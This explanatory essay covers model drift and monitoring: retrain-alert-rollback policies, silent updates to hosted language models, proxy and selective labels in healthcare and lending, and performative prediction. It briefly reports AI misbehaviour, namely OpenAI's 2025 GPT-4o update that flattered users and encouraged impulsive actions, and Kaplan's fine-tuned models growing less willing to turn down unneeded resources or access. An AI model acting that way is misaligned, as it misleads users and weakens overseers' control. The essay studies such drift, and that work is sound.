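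The sample must be random, because if the hospital followed up only flagged patients, it would still find that 53.3% deteriorate and would never discover the extra patients missed because of the new strain. Faster labelling also isn't always possible. A pathologist can label a tissue image today, but a lender has to wait to see whether a borrower defaults next year.

### Retrain, alert or roll back?

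Retraining is the obvious response to drift, but it requires recent outcomes, takes staff time and may produce a worse model. Vela and colleagues note that many high-risk industries, including healthcare, have avoided automatic retraining for such reasons. An organisation can also alert a person and keep the current model for now. If a newly installed model turns out to be worse, the organisation can roll back to the previous one.

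Sadeghian and colleagues built a system called RAR (Retrain-Alert-Rollback) that chooses among these responses. It retrains only if a detector has signalled drift, outcomes are available for at least 70% of the training window, and accuracy has fallen by more than a set amount. If there are signs of trouble but not all three conditions are met, it sends an alert.

A retrained model must then pass a two-stage trial. It first handles 20% of new cases, then all of them, while the old model keeps making predictions in the background for comparison. RAR restores the old model if the new one is clearly worse, does worse than always guessing the most common outcome, or has been receiving corrupt data. To replace the old model permanently, the new one must also be right more often than the old one in cases where only one of them is right. If the new model alone is right on 40 cases and the old one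 alone on 25, the test statistic is (40 − 25) ÷ √65, or about 1.9, which is above the required threshold of 1.

This caution delays the new model. With the study's settings, outcomes arrive 800 cases late, and it takes about 6,390 cases to detect a change, collect outcomes and complete both trial stages. A ward with 1,000 patients a month would need more than six months, so a change caused by a bad winter would be over before the new model was in place.

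The researchers tested RAR on 13 data streams, eight real and five made by inserting changes into real data. They compared it with six other policies: never responding, retraining on a schedule, retraining whenever a detector raised an alarm, only sending alerts, retraining on alarms with a trial stage, and retraining on alarms only when the expected benefit exceeded the penalty for retraining. Each policy's score was its number of correct predictions minus the penalties for its actions. The researchers measured the retraining penalty in wrong predictions, so a penalty of 100 means that retraining once is as bad as making 100 errors.

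They had predicted that RAR would never do meaningfully worse than the others, but the results did not bear this out, and no policy was best across all the streams. When retraining was penalized the same as one error, either scheduled or alarm-triggered retraining had the highest average score on every stream. That makes sense, because the penalty for a needless retrain was then very small.

RAR did better when retraining was expensive, but only up to a point. On four streams, there was a clear range of costs in which it beat scheduled retraining, alarm-triggered retraining and doing nothing:

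| Data stream | Range of retraining costs, in errors |
|---|---|
| Electricity prices, with inserted corruption followed by sudden drift | 41 to 1,013 |
| Forest cover | 146 to 1,706 |
| Forest cover, with inserted gradual drift | 162 to 1,984 |
| Electricity prices, with inserted sudden drift | 237 to 961 |

Frequent retraining was better at costs below each range, and not retraining was better at costs above it. Only one of these four streams is unaltered real data. RAR had no such range on four other streams, and on the remaining five the result varied between runs. On three of the four streams with a clear range, RAR was also compared with the policy that weighed costs, at retraining costs inside the range, and RAR did better each time. But when one retraining was counted as equal to 1,000 errors, RAR was clearly behind that policy on seven of the nine streams without a clear range.

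RAR's trial stage often did more harm than good. When each retraining was penalized as one error, removing the trial, and with it any possibility of rollback, improved RAR's score on 11 of the 13 streams. The trial was rejecting many models that would have been improvements. RAR also did badly on the stream with subtle corruption, where rollback seemed most useful. It rolled back after the corruption began in 22 of 30 runs, but its average score was about 25,800 points below that of alarm-triggered retraining.

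That result may understate the danger of retraining on corrupt data, because the corruption lasted until the end of the stream and the retrained models were never tested on a repaired feed. On the stream where the corruption ended, RAR beat alarm-triggered retraining, but only by about 200 points in 31,000, and alarm-triggered retraining did better with a different type of model.

RAR's clearest advantage was that it produced fewer retrains with no apparent cause. On the stream with an inserted sudden drift, it retrained twice per run before the drift began, compared with 17 times for alarm-triggered retraining. Some of these retrains may have been justified, because the original data already contained drift. But in a hospital where staff must review every new model, 15 fewer reviews could matter more than a small difference in accuracy.

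To use these results, a hospital would have to know how the cost of retraining compares with the cost of an error, which depends on the kind of error. Suppose it costs £20,000 to retrain, check and install a model. If the typical error is a false alarm that wastes £20 of a nurse's time, retraining costs as much as 1,000 errors. If the typical error is a missed deterioration that costs £10,000, retraining costs as much as two errors. The study counted every error equally, so the hospital can't use it to choose a policy when one kind of error is so much worse than the other.

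The settings don't transfer easily either. Sadeghian and colleagues tried 21 changes to the settings, one at a time, and ten helped on one group of streams but hurt on another. They advise anyone adopting the system to repeat these tests on their own data. They also warn that an automatic rollback can restore, without anyone noticing, a model whose known faults were the reason for retraining, and recommend keeping a person involved when the decisions are high-stakes.

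## What drifts in a deployed generative system?

The ward's risk model stayed the same while the ward's patients changed. The language model that writes the handover notes can change too, because the hospital probably pays an outside company to run it. That company can alter the model overnight while the hospital's software keeps sending requests to the same model name.

Concept drift, a change in P(Y|X), assumes that each input X has an outcome Y that eventually shows whether the prediction was right. A request for a handover note has no such Y, because many different notes would be acceptable. The hospital can instead repeat a fixed set of requests and use a rule g to sort each answer into one of a few outcomes, such as "every dose matches the prescription record" and "at least one dose doesn't". The system's behaviour has drifted if the same requests now produce those outcomes at different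 rates. What counts as drift depends on g, so a rule that checks only doses won't detect that a note leaves out an allergy.

### What can change

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) divides the changes a provider can make into three layers. A provider can change the model by training it further or by storing its weights (the numbers it learned) at lower precision to save money. It can change the surrounding system by adding safety filters, changing the tools, editing the system prompt (the standing instructions that accompany every request) or changing the rules for routing requests to servers. Surface changes make a provider's chatbot behave differently from its API, the interface that other companies' software uses.

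The hospital can also cause drift by rewriting its own prompt or changing the documents that the system retrieves before answering. *RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026) gives the example of a question about a supplier's returns policy. The answer will be wrong if the system retrieves an outdated policy, and the citation will make it look well supported. Without retrieval, a model relies on facts from before its training ended, so it may recommend a dose that the hospital's guidelines have since changed.

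Users' requests change as well. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that people had started asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which the company had seen much less of a year earlier. This resembles covariate shift, and tests built from older requests will miss it.

### Drift and ordinary randomness

A language model's output is usually partly random, so two different answers to the same request don't show that anything has changed. A setting called temperature controls how random the output is. At zero, the model should always produce the most likely next word and so give the same answer every time.

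Nicholson (2026), in *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, ran each prompt 20 or 30 times on two small models to measure how much their answers varied. At temperature zero, the number of distinct answers was 24% of the number of runs for gpt-4o-mini, which OpenAI hosts, and 9% for Llama 3.1 8B, which ran on a local machine. In 30 runs, that is about seven different answers from the first model and three from the second. Small changes to the wording of the prompt raised the figures to 57% and 27%. At a temperature of 0.7, nearly every run gave a new answer.

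The experiment can't show whether hosting caused the extra variation, because the two systems differed in both model and hosting. Nicholson also counted every difference in wording, so a harmless paraphrase counted as much as a changed dose. Still, a hospital that compares single answers from before and after an update will often see a meaningless difference.

### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 on the same questions. When asked whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime, GPT-4 fell from 84.0% accuracy to 51.1%. The share of its generated programs that worked without editing fell from 52% to 10%. Other results improved, including the accuracy of the older GPT-3.5 on the prime-number questions, which rose from 49.6% to 76.2%.

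Many readers took the study as proof that GPT-4 had become less capable. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* disputed this, arguing that a model can keep an ability but stop showing it in response to a particular prompt. The first version of the study had tested only prime numbers, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100%. The critics added 500 composite numbers without small factors and found that the March version nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite". They also pointed out that many programs failed only because the June version added text around the code.

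The final version of the study used equal numbers of primes and composites, and its results partly support both sides. They imply that the March model correctly identified 97.6% of the primes and 70.4% of the composites, so it wasn't simply guessing "prime", although many of these composites were easy because they had small factors. The June model correctly identified 2.4% of the primes and 99.8% of the composites.

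Most of the fall came from a change in how GPT-4 responded to the instruction to think step by step. Its average answer shrank from 638 characters to about four. Without that instruction, accuracy fell from 59.6% in March to 51.0% in June, a drop of 8.6 percentage points instead of 32.9.

A change in output format can break a product even if the model has lost no ability. Software that runs generated code directly will fail on correct code if the model puts commentary around it. The software developer Willison (2023) doubted that GPT-4 had got worse and suspected that people were noticing more flaws as the novelty wore off. But he also asked how anyone could build dependable software on a platform that changed every few months without documentation.

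### Changes that users noticed first

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company had tested the update on stored questions, where the results looked good, and on a small group of users, who liked it. Neither test measured sycophancy. Some expert testers had said the update felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results.

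User feedback and other early signals made the problem clear within two days of the full release, and OpenAI began restoring the previous version on 28 April. It hadn't announced the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle.

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* explains that faults in the software that runs the models made Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025. One sent some requests to servers configured for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 from 5 August, and the share rose to 16% in the worst hour on 31 August after a routine change to how the company distributed traffic. Another fault occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. A third could make the model discard the most likely next word.

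Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic couldn't at first distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback. Willison points out in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* that many such complaints turn out to be unfounded. Anthropic's tests missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Averages also hide a fault this rare. Even if every misrouted request had failed, the overall failure rate would have risen by at most 0.8 percentage points in early August. Some users fared much worse than average because their follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server.

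A 2026 case involved Anthropic's own products, mainly its coding assistant Claude Code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes:

- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning to reduce delays, and told users about it.
- On 26 March, it introduced a fault that repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning in any session that had been idle for more than an hour.
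- On 16 April, it added an instruction to keep final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more.

Users again noticed the problems before the company's tests detected them. Fortune (2026) reported cancelled subscriptions and an AMD executive's complaint that the tool was "unusable for complex engineering tasks". The deletion fault was hard to reproduce because it occurred only in sessions that had been idle, and unrelated internal experiments hid it from Anthropic's staff. The new instruction had passed several weeks of testing, but one test in a broader set later showed a 3% drop. Developers who used the same models through the API were unaffected, so a customer who knows which model a product uses still can't assume that the product will stay the same.

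### What providers disclose

A silent update is a change that materially affects a system's behaviour but is not publicly disclosed. To find out how easily outsiders could learn of such changes, Abraham and Bucknall scored nine model providers on up to 29 questions, using public documents and ordinary API access. The average score was 16.4 points out of 37.

All nine providers use version numbers or dates in some model names, but only five document a version that customers can pin, or keep using unchanged. Only two publish a central list of the version each general name currently points to. DeepSeek's general name "deepseek-chat" covered ten documented releases in 19 months. Seven of the providers also run a chatbot, and none of them discloses which dated version its chatbot uses.

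No provider gave outsiders a way to verify that the model answering their requests was the one described in its published safety tests. Such verification is technically possible in at least some cases. Replicate, which hosts other developers' models, identifies each deployment by a code calculated from its contents, so customers can check whether it has changed.

The scores measure disclosure, so a low score doesn't show that a provider has made silent updates. The scores also depend on one rater's judgment, although a co-author checked the evidence behind them.

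### How small a change can a test detect?

Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same API name. Kaplan (2026) reports in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* that the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed by the second test. Kaplan criticises this and similar studies for not stating how small a change they could reliably detect.

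To measure that, Kaplan first compared two sets of answers from the same unchanged model, so the true difference was zero. One group of questions tested whether a model would turn down resources or access it didn't need. Across 40 such comparisons, two differences on these questions were statistically significant, about as many as chance would produce.

Kaplan then deliberately created drift by training two small models on 6,000 medical answers, some of them subtly harmful. One of the models, Qwen3.5-9B, can reason before answering or answer directly. The table shows the percentage-point change in how often Qwen3.5-9B turned down unneeded resources or access, compared with a version trained only on correct medical answers.

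| Harmful share of the training answers | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 |

With 30 questions, each in six wordings, the test could usually detect a change of about three points when the model reasoned. This ruled out a large change in the reasoned answers at 75%, but the same model was 30 points worse when it answered directly. A customer who tested only with reasoning could approve the model, then switch reasoning off to save money and get very different behaviour. Kaplan didn't test any provider's updates, and the pattern may not hold for larger models.

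An overall score can also hide a change in one kind of behaviour. In a preliminary run across seven kinds of behaviour, the overall score fell by 2.6 points, which was within the noise, while the score for turning down unneeded resources fell by about 18 points. Changes in the rate of rare failures take far more data to detect. A tester needs about 4,000 independent answers from each version to tell a failure rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9%.

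### Testing an update before adopting it

A hospital can pin a dated version of its model and test each new version before switching. Providers eventually retire old versions, so the hospital can't pin one indefinitely. A fault in the serving software can also affect a pinned model, so the hospital needs to repeat its tests even when the version hasn't changed.

*Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes that customers write down what a system must do, group their test requests by risk type, and set a threshold for each group. A "compatibility gate" then holds an update for review if any group misses its threshold. For a coding assistant, the paper suggests requiring a pass rate above 95% on complex database code, correct formatting in every structured output, and no security violations.

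Chishti and colleagues tried the approach on seven Claude models with 25 prompts, running each prompt three to five times. A database function from Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next, which they took as a sign of a silent change. With so few runs, randomness could also explain it. Five successes in a row are compatible with a true failure rate as high as 45% at 95% confidence, and it takes about 300 consecutive successes to bring that limit down to 1%. They acknowledge that they chose their thresholds by intuition and that the right number of runs is an open question.

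Abbas and colleagues propose a simple drift statistic, the share of requests whose outcome differs between two versions:

$$D = \Pr[g_{\text{old}}(x) \neq g_{\text{new}}(x)]$$

Suppose the hospital keeps 500 old patient records as a fixed test set. Each version of the model writes two notes for every record, and a program checks whether all the doses in each note match the prescription record.

| Comparison | Records with different results |
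|---|---|
| Old version, first note and second note | 30 (6%) |
| New version, first note and second note | 20 (4%) |
| Old version and new version, first notes | 50 (10%) |

D is 10%, but some of that is each version's disagreement with itself. If the old version passes on a given record with probability p and the new one with probability q, the expected disagreement between versions, minus the average of their self-disagreements, is

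$$\big[p(1-q) + q(1-p)\big] - \tfrac{1}{2}\big[2p(1-p) + 2q(1-q)\big] = (p-q)^2$$

The excess is zero if the update hasn't changed any record's chance of passing. Here the average self-disagreement is 5%, which leaves an excess of 5%. The excess would be the same if 25 of the 500 records had switched between always passing and always failing.

D doesn't show whether an update made the notes better or worse. Suppose that only the old version passed in 38 of the 50 differing records, and only the new version passed in the other 12. The new version then passes 26 fewer records, a drop of 5.2 percentage points. Dividing 26 by √50 gives about 3.7, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance.

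If the old version passed 92% of the records, the new one passes 86.8%, and a gate that requires 85% overall would let it through. But suppose that patients on insulin account for 50 of the records and 20 of the 26 extra failures. Their pass rate has dropped by 40 points, compared with 1.3 points for everyone else. A separate pass-rate threshold for patients on insulin would catch the drop.

The statistic also doesn't detect any change that leaves the outcome category the same. If the new version omits allergies but copies every dose correctly, D stays at the level expected from ordinary randomness. The hospital would need a separate check for allergies.

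A fixed test set also becomes outdated. Abbas and colleagues recommend testing each update on a fresh set of requests as well, which can reveal problems with questions users have only recently begun to ask. Staff must keep the expected answers current, since a new guideline can make a previously correct dose wrong.

### When the judge changes too

A program can compare doses, but deciding whether a note is clear and complete takes a person or another language model. Kaplan argues that a model used as a judge doesn't have to be more capable than the model it tests. If the judge has the same biases before and after the tested model is updated, they cancel when the tester compares the two scores. But a hosted judge can also change without notice, just like the model it tests.

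A judge model's approval rate can fall because the judge has become stricter, even if the note-writing model has not got worse. Suppose the judge approved 450 of 500 notes in March and approves 420 of 500 new notes on the same records in June. If the hospital kept the March notes, it can rescore them with the June judge. If only 422 are now approved, the judge has become stricter, and the new notes are about as good by its current standards as the old ones. The hospital can reduce the risk of mistaking a change in the judge for a change in the notes by running a judge with fixed weights on its own computers and regularly checking it on notes that staff have already rated.

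Even an unchanged judge model can give a misleading comparison between versions of a system. The model that Kaplan used to judge medical advice labelled only 77% of known harmful answers as harmful. If it labels safe answers correctly, a true rise of 10 percentage points in harmful advice will appear as a rise of 7.7 points. A judge's biases may also affect the two versions differently if the update changes the style of the answers. For example, if a judge gives longer notes higher scores, a new version that writes longer notes will score higher for length alone.

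## Why can an accurate predictor fail to serve its purpose?

A hospital buys a model to get help to patients in time. Drift monitoring can show that the model still predicts its label as well as it did in testing, but accurate predictions may not achieve that purpose. The label may record something other than what the hospital cares about, or it may exist only for people whom staff treated in a certain way. Even when the label is the right one, a correct prediction doesn't help patients if nobody can act on it effectively.

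### When the label stands in for something else

Suppose the ward's model learned to predict transfers to intensive care, because the hospital's records don't show deterioration directly. Of the 100 patients who deteriorate, 60 go to intensive care. The other 40 stay on the ward because no bed is free or because they are too frail to benefit. A model that predicted transfers with 100% accuracy would still miss those 40 patients.

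A transfer is a proxy label here because it stands in for the outcome the hospital cares about. Guerdan and colleagues call the gap between the proxy and that outcome "outcome measurement error". Coston and colleagues treat it as a problem of construct validity, which is whether a measure captures the concept its designers intended. An ordinary accuracy test can't detect the gap because the test data contain the same proxy.

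The best-known case comes from programmes that give US patients with complex needs extra appointments and dedicated nurses. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied Optum's Impact Pro, an algorithm that a large academic hospital used to choose patients for such a programme. They had records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. The algorithm predicted how much each patient's care would cost. The hospital automatically put forward patients with scores in the top 3%, and asked doctors to consider others in the top 45%.

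The algorithm predicted cost almost equally well for Black and White patients. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, Black patients later cost an average of $35,541 and White patients $34,059. But at the cut-off for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients 3.8. Black patients cost about $1,800 less a year than White patients with the same number of illnesses, because they received less care. The algorithm didn't use race as an input, but by predicting cost correctly it underestimated how ill Black patients were.

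To measure the effect on selection, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients from below it, until the two groups were equally ill at the cut-off. The share of automatically selected patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

They also trained three new models on the same hospital's data, changing only the label, and looked at the 3% of patients whom each model scored highest:

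| Label | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Black share of the top 3% |
|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 26.7% |

Changing the label from total costs to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients, to 26.7%. That is still far below the simulation's 46.5%, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because the simulation used patients' actual illnesses, while the new model had to predict them.

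Optum repeated the analysis on nearly 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias, according to *Common healthcare algorithm biased, reduces care for black patients* in Becker's Hospital Review. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, the company worked with Obermeyer's team on a version that used variables other than cost, which reduced the bias by 84%. Optum still called the researchers' conclusion "misleading", because hospitals were meant to combine the cost model with other information, especially the doctor's expertise.

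The study's figures undercut that defence. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have produced 18.3%, and the difference is small enough to be due to chance. Doctors therefore corrected little of the bias, if any.

New York regulators told UnitedHealth, Optum's parent company, to show that the algorithm wasn't discriminatory or stop using it (FOX 5 NY, *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm*). Four years after the study, *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) still listed Impact Pro among systems in use, with healthcare costs as its target. The 84% reduction shows that a better label was available, but not that hospitals ever received the improved version.

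### When only some people have a label

Suppose a lender receives 1,000 applications, approves 600 and later finds that 30 of those borrowers defaulted. Nobody knows how many of the 400 refused applicants would have defaulted, so the default rate for all applicants could be anywhere from 3% to 43%. This is called the selective labels problem. Courts have it too, because only released defendants can miss a trial date or be rearrested while awaiting trial.

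A model trained on approved loans can learn a rule that is wrong for other applicants. Suppose loan officers approved people on low incomes only after seeing proof that they were about to start a better-paid job, but didn't record that proof. These borrowers repaid well, so the model learns that a low income doesn't raise the risk of default. If the lender then lets the model decide, the model will approve people on low incomes who have no such job. Testing the model on more of the officers' approved loans wouldn't reveal the mistake, because the officers had screened those borrowers too.

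Guerdan and colleagues separate the problems mixed together in this example. Outcomes are missing for the refused applicants (selective labels), and those applicants differ from the approved ones (selection bias). The unrecorded job offer affected both the decision and the repayment (confounding). Their framework also includes intervention effects, such as when good treatment in the past makes some patients look low-risk. Wang and colleagues describe a hospital model that rated patients with asthma as less likely to be readmitted because doctors tended to send them to intensive care.

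These four problems arise only when the decision affects the outcome or whether anyone observes it. A model that counts objects in a photograph has none of them, although its labels can still contain measurement error.

Missing labels can also make a model look fairer than it is. Coston and colleagues cite a study of consumer lending in which the differences in a model's performance between groups were notably larger among all applicants than among those with approved loans.

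If the lender has recorded everything that influenced both approval and repayment, it can use statistical methods to estimate how the refused applicants would have done. It can't do that here because the job offer wasn't recorded. The lender could more dependably estimate their default rate by approving a small random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse. If 10 out of 50 default, the rate among refused applicants is probably between 11% and 33%, which narrows the range for all applicants from 3–43% to about 7–16%. The lender would lose money on the loans that default, but a court would find it much harder to justify releasing defendants at random.

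### When a correct prediction doesn't help

Suppose the hospital hires a specialist nurse who can look after 20 patients. Each patient in one group has an 80% chance of deteriorating, which the nurse can reduce only to 75% because their illness is advanced. Each patient in another group has a 40% chance, which the nurse can reduce to 15%. Looking after 20 patients from the first group would prevent one deterioration on average, compared with five from the second. If the hospital used an accurate risk score to assign the nurse to the patients at highest risk, the nurse would look after the first group.

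Obermeyer and colleagues point out that health systems targeting patients by risk usually assume those with the greatest needs will benefit most. Testing this assumption requires estimating how much treatment changes each group's risk. Ordinary records can't provide that estimate directly, because they show each patient's outcome with or without treatment, but not both.

Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System gave researchers an unusual chance to study both a model's accuracy and its results. From 2012 to 2023, it used more than 40 facts about each middle-school student to predict whether they would finish high school on time. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton et al., 2023) examined its predictions for about 215,000 eighth-graders.

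The predictions were fairly accurate, with an AUC of 0.80. Nearly 97% of students labelled low-risk graduated on time, compared with 83% of moderate-risk students and fewer than 70% of high-risk students. The scores were too pessimistic, but they ranked students in roughly the right order. The ranking was less fair between racial groups. Among students whose actual chance of graduating was 80%, the predicted chance was around 35% for White students and closer to 60% for non-White students, so a school that prioritized students strictly by score would help the White students first.

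The researchers used a regression discontinuity design to test whether the labels helped students. The system assigned labels by comparing each score, with an allowance for error, to a fixed cut-off. Students just above and just below the cut-off are nearly alike, but one group gets the high-risk label and the other gets the moderate one. If the graduation rate jumps at the cut-off, the label is the likely cause.

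Among 1,888 students close to the cut-off, the high-risk label raised the graduation rate by an estimated 4.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.0 to 11.6). Being labeled moderate risk instead of low risk raised it by an estimated 2.2 points (−2.7 to 7.1).

These results are compatible with no effect and with a large one, so they don't show that the system failed. They also concern only students near the cut-offs. If schools gave the same help to high-risk and moderate-risk students, the comparison would miss the benefit. If the 4.8 points applied to every high-risk student, about 340 more students in each year group would graduate, raising the state's graduation rate by half a point.

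A school can have an accurate prediction that a student will leave without knowing how to prevent it. The education department advised schools to attend to high-risk students first. But according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), the department gave no prescriptive guidance on how to act on the scores, and there was no systematic record of what help students received. Perdomo and colleagues describe a randomised trial of early warning systems in 73 Midwestern schools. After a year, chronic absence had fallen slightly in the schools with a system, but suspensions and low grades had not.

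The second part of the Wisconsin study tested whether schools needed individual predictions. The researchers trained one model on all the data and another only on facts about schools and districts, such as their size and budget. They compared the 11% of students whom each model rated most at risk. The graduation rate was 61% in the full model's group and 68% in the school-level model's group. Perdomo and colleagues argue that an intervention that raised a student's chance of graduating by five percentage points would produce as many extra graduates in either group, because hardly anyone in either was already certain to graduate.

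That conclusion depends on how the intervention works. In the test set of about 40,000 students, each group contains about 4,400. If help adds five percentage points to every student's chance of graduating, it produces about 220 extra graduates in each group. If it instead rescues one in eight of the students who would otherwise drop out, it produces about 215 extra graduates in the full model's group, which contains about 1,716 such students, and about 176 in the other, which contains about 1,408. Individual prediction would then be worthwhile if the difference justified its cost. The estimates from the cut-offs are too noisy to show which assumption is closer to the truth.

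School-level targeting also overlooks struggling students in good schools, but it allows remedies, such as smaller classes, that can't be identified from any one student's score. Five of the state's more than 500 high schools account for 10% of its dropouts. Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that predictions for whole schools or districts offer "a much more actionable way of improving graduation outcomes".

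An organisation may benefit more from spending money to act on predictions than to improve them. *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (2025) compares the two with a prediction-access ratio, the marginal value of expanding access divided by the marginal value of better prediction. On the understaffed ward, where nurses reach only 120 of the 150 flagged patients, they catch on average 64 of the 80 who would deteriorate. Extra staff would let them reach 135 patients and catch 72, a gain of 8. A better model that made 88 of the 150 flags correct would let the existing nurses catch 70.4, a gain of 6.4. The ratio is 8 ÷ 6.4, or 1.25, so the extra staff are the better choice unless they cost over 25% more than the better model.

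### Is the whole class of systems flawed?

Wang and colleagues argue that problems like these recur wherever organisations use machine learning to predict a person's future and then make decisions about that person based on the prediction, a practice they call predictive optimization. The ward's model fits this definition loosely, because a nurse or doctor still makes the decision.

"Against Predictive Optimization" identifies seven flaws. Three are described above: a good prediction may not lead to a good decision, the label may be a poor proxy, and the training data may not match the people the system is used on. The others are that social outcomes are hard to predict, that performance differs between groups in ways no technical change can fix, that people can't properly contest decisions, and that people change their behaviour to get a better score. Mismatched training data led courts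 in some parts of the US to detain too many people. Violent reoffending there was less than a tenth as common as in the data used to train their risk tool.

Wang and colleagues compiled 47 examples from 387 articles, reports and web pages, and chose eight for close study, including Impact Pro and tools for bail, hiring and child welfare. They found concrete or partial evidence of every flaw in all eight. They conclude that such systems are illegitimate by default, and that developers should have to justify each one before anyone uses it.

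The evidence is weaker than "every flaw in every system" suggests. Partial evidence could come from a related system or the researchers' own reasoning, and for Velogica, a life insurance tool, they had at most partial evidence for any of the seven flaws. They also chose the eight systems for their importance and available documentation, so the sample can't show how common the flaws are elsewhere. The flaws don't always occur together, either. In Wisconsin, dropout was fairly predictable, and the weakness was in what happened after the prediction.

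A common reply is that somebody has to make these decisions, so a flawed predictor should be compared with the people it would replace or assist. Guerdan and colleagues note a long line of research in which statistical risk assessments outperformed expert judgment at many prediction tasks. The Obermeyer study also contains some evidence for this reply. The patients who joined the programme had 3.3% of all the active chronic conditions in the hospital's data. Choosing the same number of patients by predicted cost would have covered 4.7%, and by predicted illness 7.6%. Even selection by cost, the wrong label, would therefore have reached sicker patients than the existing process did, though this isn't a pure test of doctors' judgment because enrolment also depended on administrative rules.

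Bail provides a more direct comparison. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues faced the problem of selective labels, because nobody knows what jailed defendants would have done if released. They addressed this by comparing judges who differ in leniency. Suppose two judges see similar groups of 100 defendants. The lenient judge releases 90. The strict judge releases 80, and 14 of those 80 miss court or commit a crime. The researcher has the model pick the 10 riskiest of the lenient judge's 90, whose outcomes are all known, to jail. If only 11 of the remaining 80 do either, the model has done better than the strict judge while jailing the same number of people.

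Kleinberg and colleagues estimated that using a model could reduce crime without jailing more people, or reduce jailing without increasing crime. But the estimate came from a simulation, and real judges might overrule the model in the wrong cases. Judges may also care about things the label leaves out, such as whether a defendant has children to look after. Coston and colleagues call the resulting error omitted payoff bias, where a model looks better than it is because the test counts only one of several goals.

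Wang and colleagues accept that human judgment is noisy, costly and biased, and that a flawed system might be legitimate if every alternative does serious harm. But they consider alternatives besides unaided expert judgment, including simple published rules, lotteries among qualified applicants, and changes that make the resource less scarce. The argument that humans also err is therefore strongest for decisions such as bail, which a judge must make anyway. It is weaker in a case like Wisconsin's, where the state could fund the worst-performing schools without scoring any student.

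### What can a developer check before deployment?

A developer can start with the Oracle Test, a thought experiment that Guerdan and colleagues take from earlier work on child welfare. The developer supposes that the model predicts its label perfectly and looks for the problems that would remain. If the model trained on intensive care transfers predicted them perfectly, it would still miss the 40 patients who deteriorate without a transfer. Coston and colleagues suggest writing down what one would ask someone who knew the future, comparing that with the recorded outcomes, and noting for which people the two are likely to differ.

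If the records contain several plausible outcomes, the developer can train the model on one and test it against the others, separately for each group of people. Comparing Impact Pro's scores with patients' illnesses as well as their costs would have exposed its bias before any hospital used it. This check can miss a flaw that the outcomes share. Cost and the number of recorded diagnoses, for example, will both be too low for people who seldom see a doctor.

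When labels are selective, the developer should list which people have no recorded outcome and which past decisions caused this. A sensitivity analysis can then show how much worse these people would have to do before the model stopped being worth using. If they could plausibly do that badly, the developer needs new data, such as the lender's random sample.

The developer also needs to specify what action should follow each prediction, who will carry it out, and what evidence shows that it works for people at that level of risk. The developer can test the action in a small trial before building the model. The model should then have to beat a simpler method, such as ranking schools by their graduation rates, on both accuracy and the number of people helped.

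Coston and colleagues warn that checklists tend to be designed as if a system will go ahead once staff have ticked every box. They would start by discussing whether a model is appropriate for the decision at all. A developer who first asks this after finishing the model will find it much harder to answer no.

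## What happens to measured accuracy once people act on predictions?

When people act on a model's predictions, they can change the outcomes used to measure its accuracy. Suppose a hospital has used a model for a year and evaluates it as it did in testing, by comparing the model's flags with what happened to the patients. Those outcomes now partly reflect the treatment staff gave because of the flags. Effective treatment can make an accurate model look inaccurate, and a harmful policy can make a model look better than it did in testing.

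Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call predictions performative when they influence the outcome they aim to predict. In their example, a bank charges a high interest rate to an applicant it expects to default, and the high rate makes default more likely. Developers usually test a model with parameters θ on a fixed distribution of cases. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues instead use D(θ), the distribution of inputs and outcomes that arises once people act on that model. Its performative risk is its average error on those cases:

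$$PR(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim D(\theta)}\,\ell(Z;\theta)$$

Here Z is a case, with its inputs and outcome, and ℓ is the penalty for a wrong prediction. The idea is broader than outcome performativity because the inputs can change too. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives the example of a patient who exaggerates symptoms because high-risk patients get extra follow-up care.

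Low performative risk means only that predictions come true. A bank could achieve it by charging risky applicants so much that they all default.

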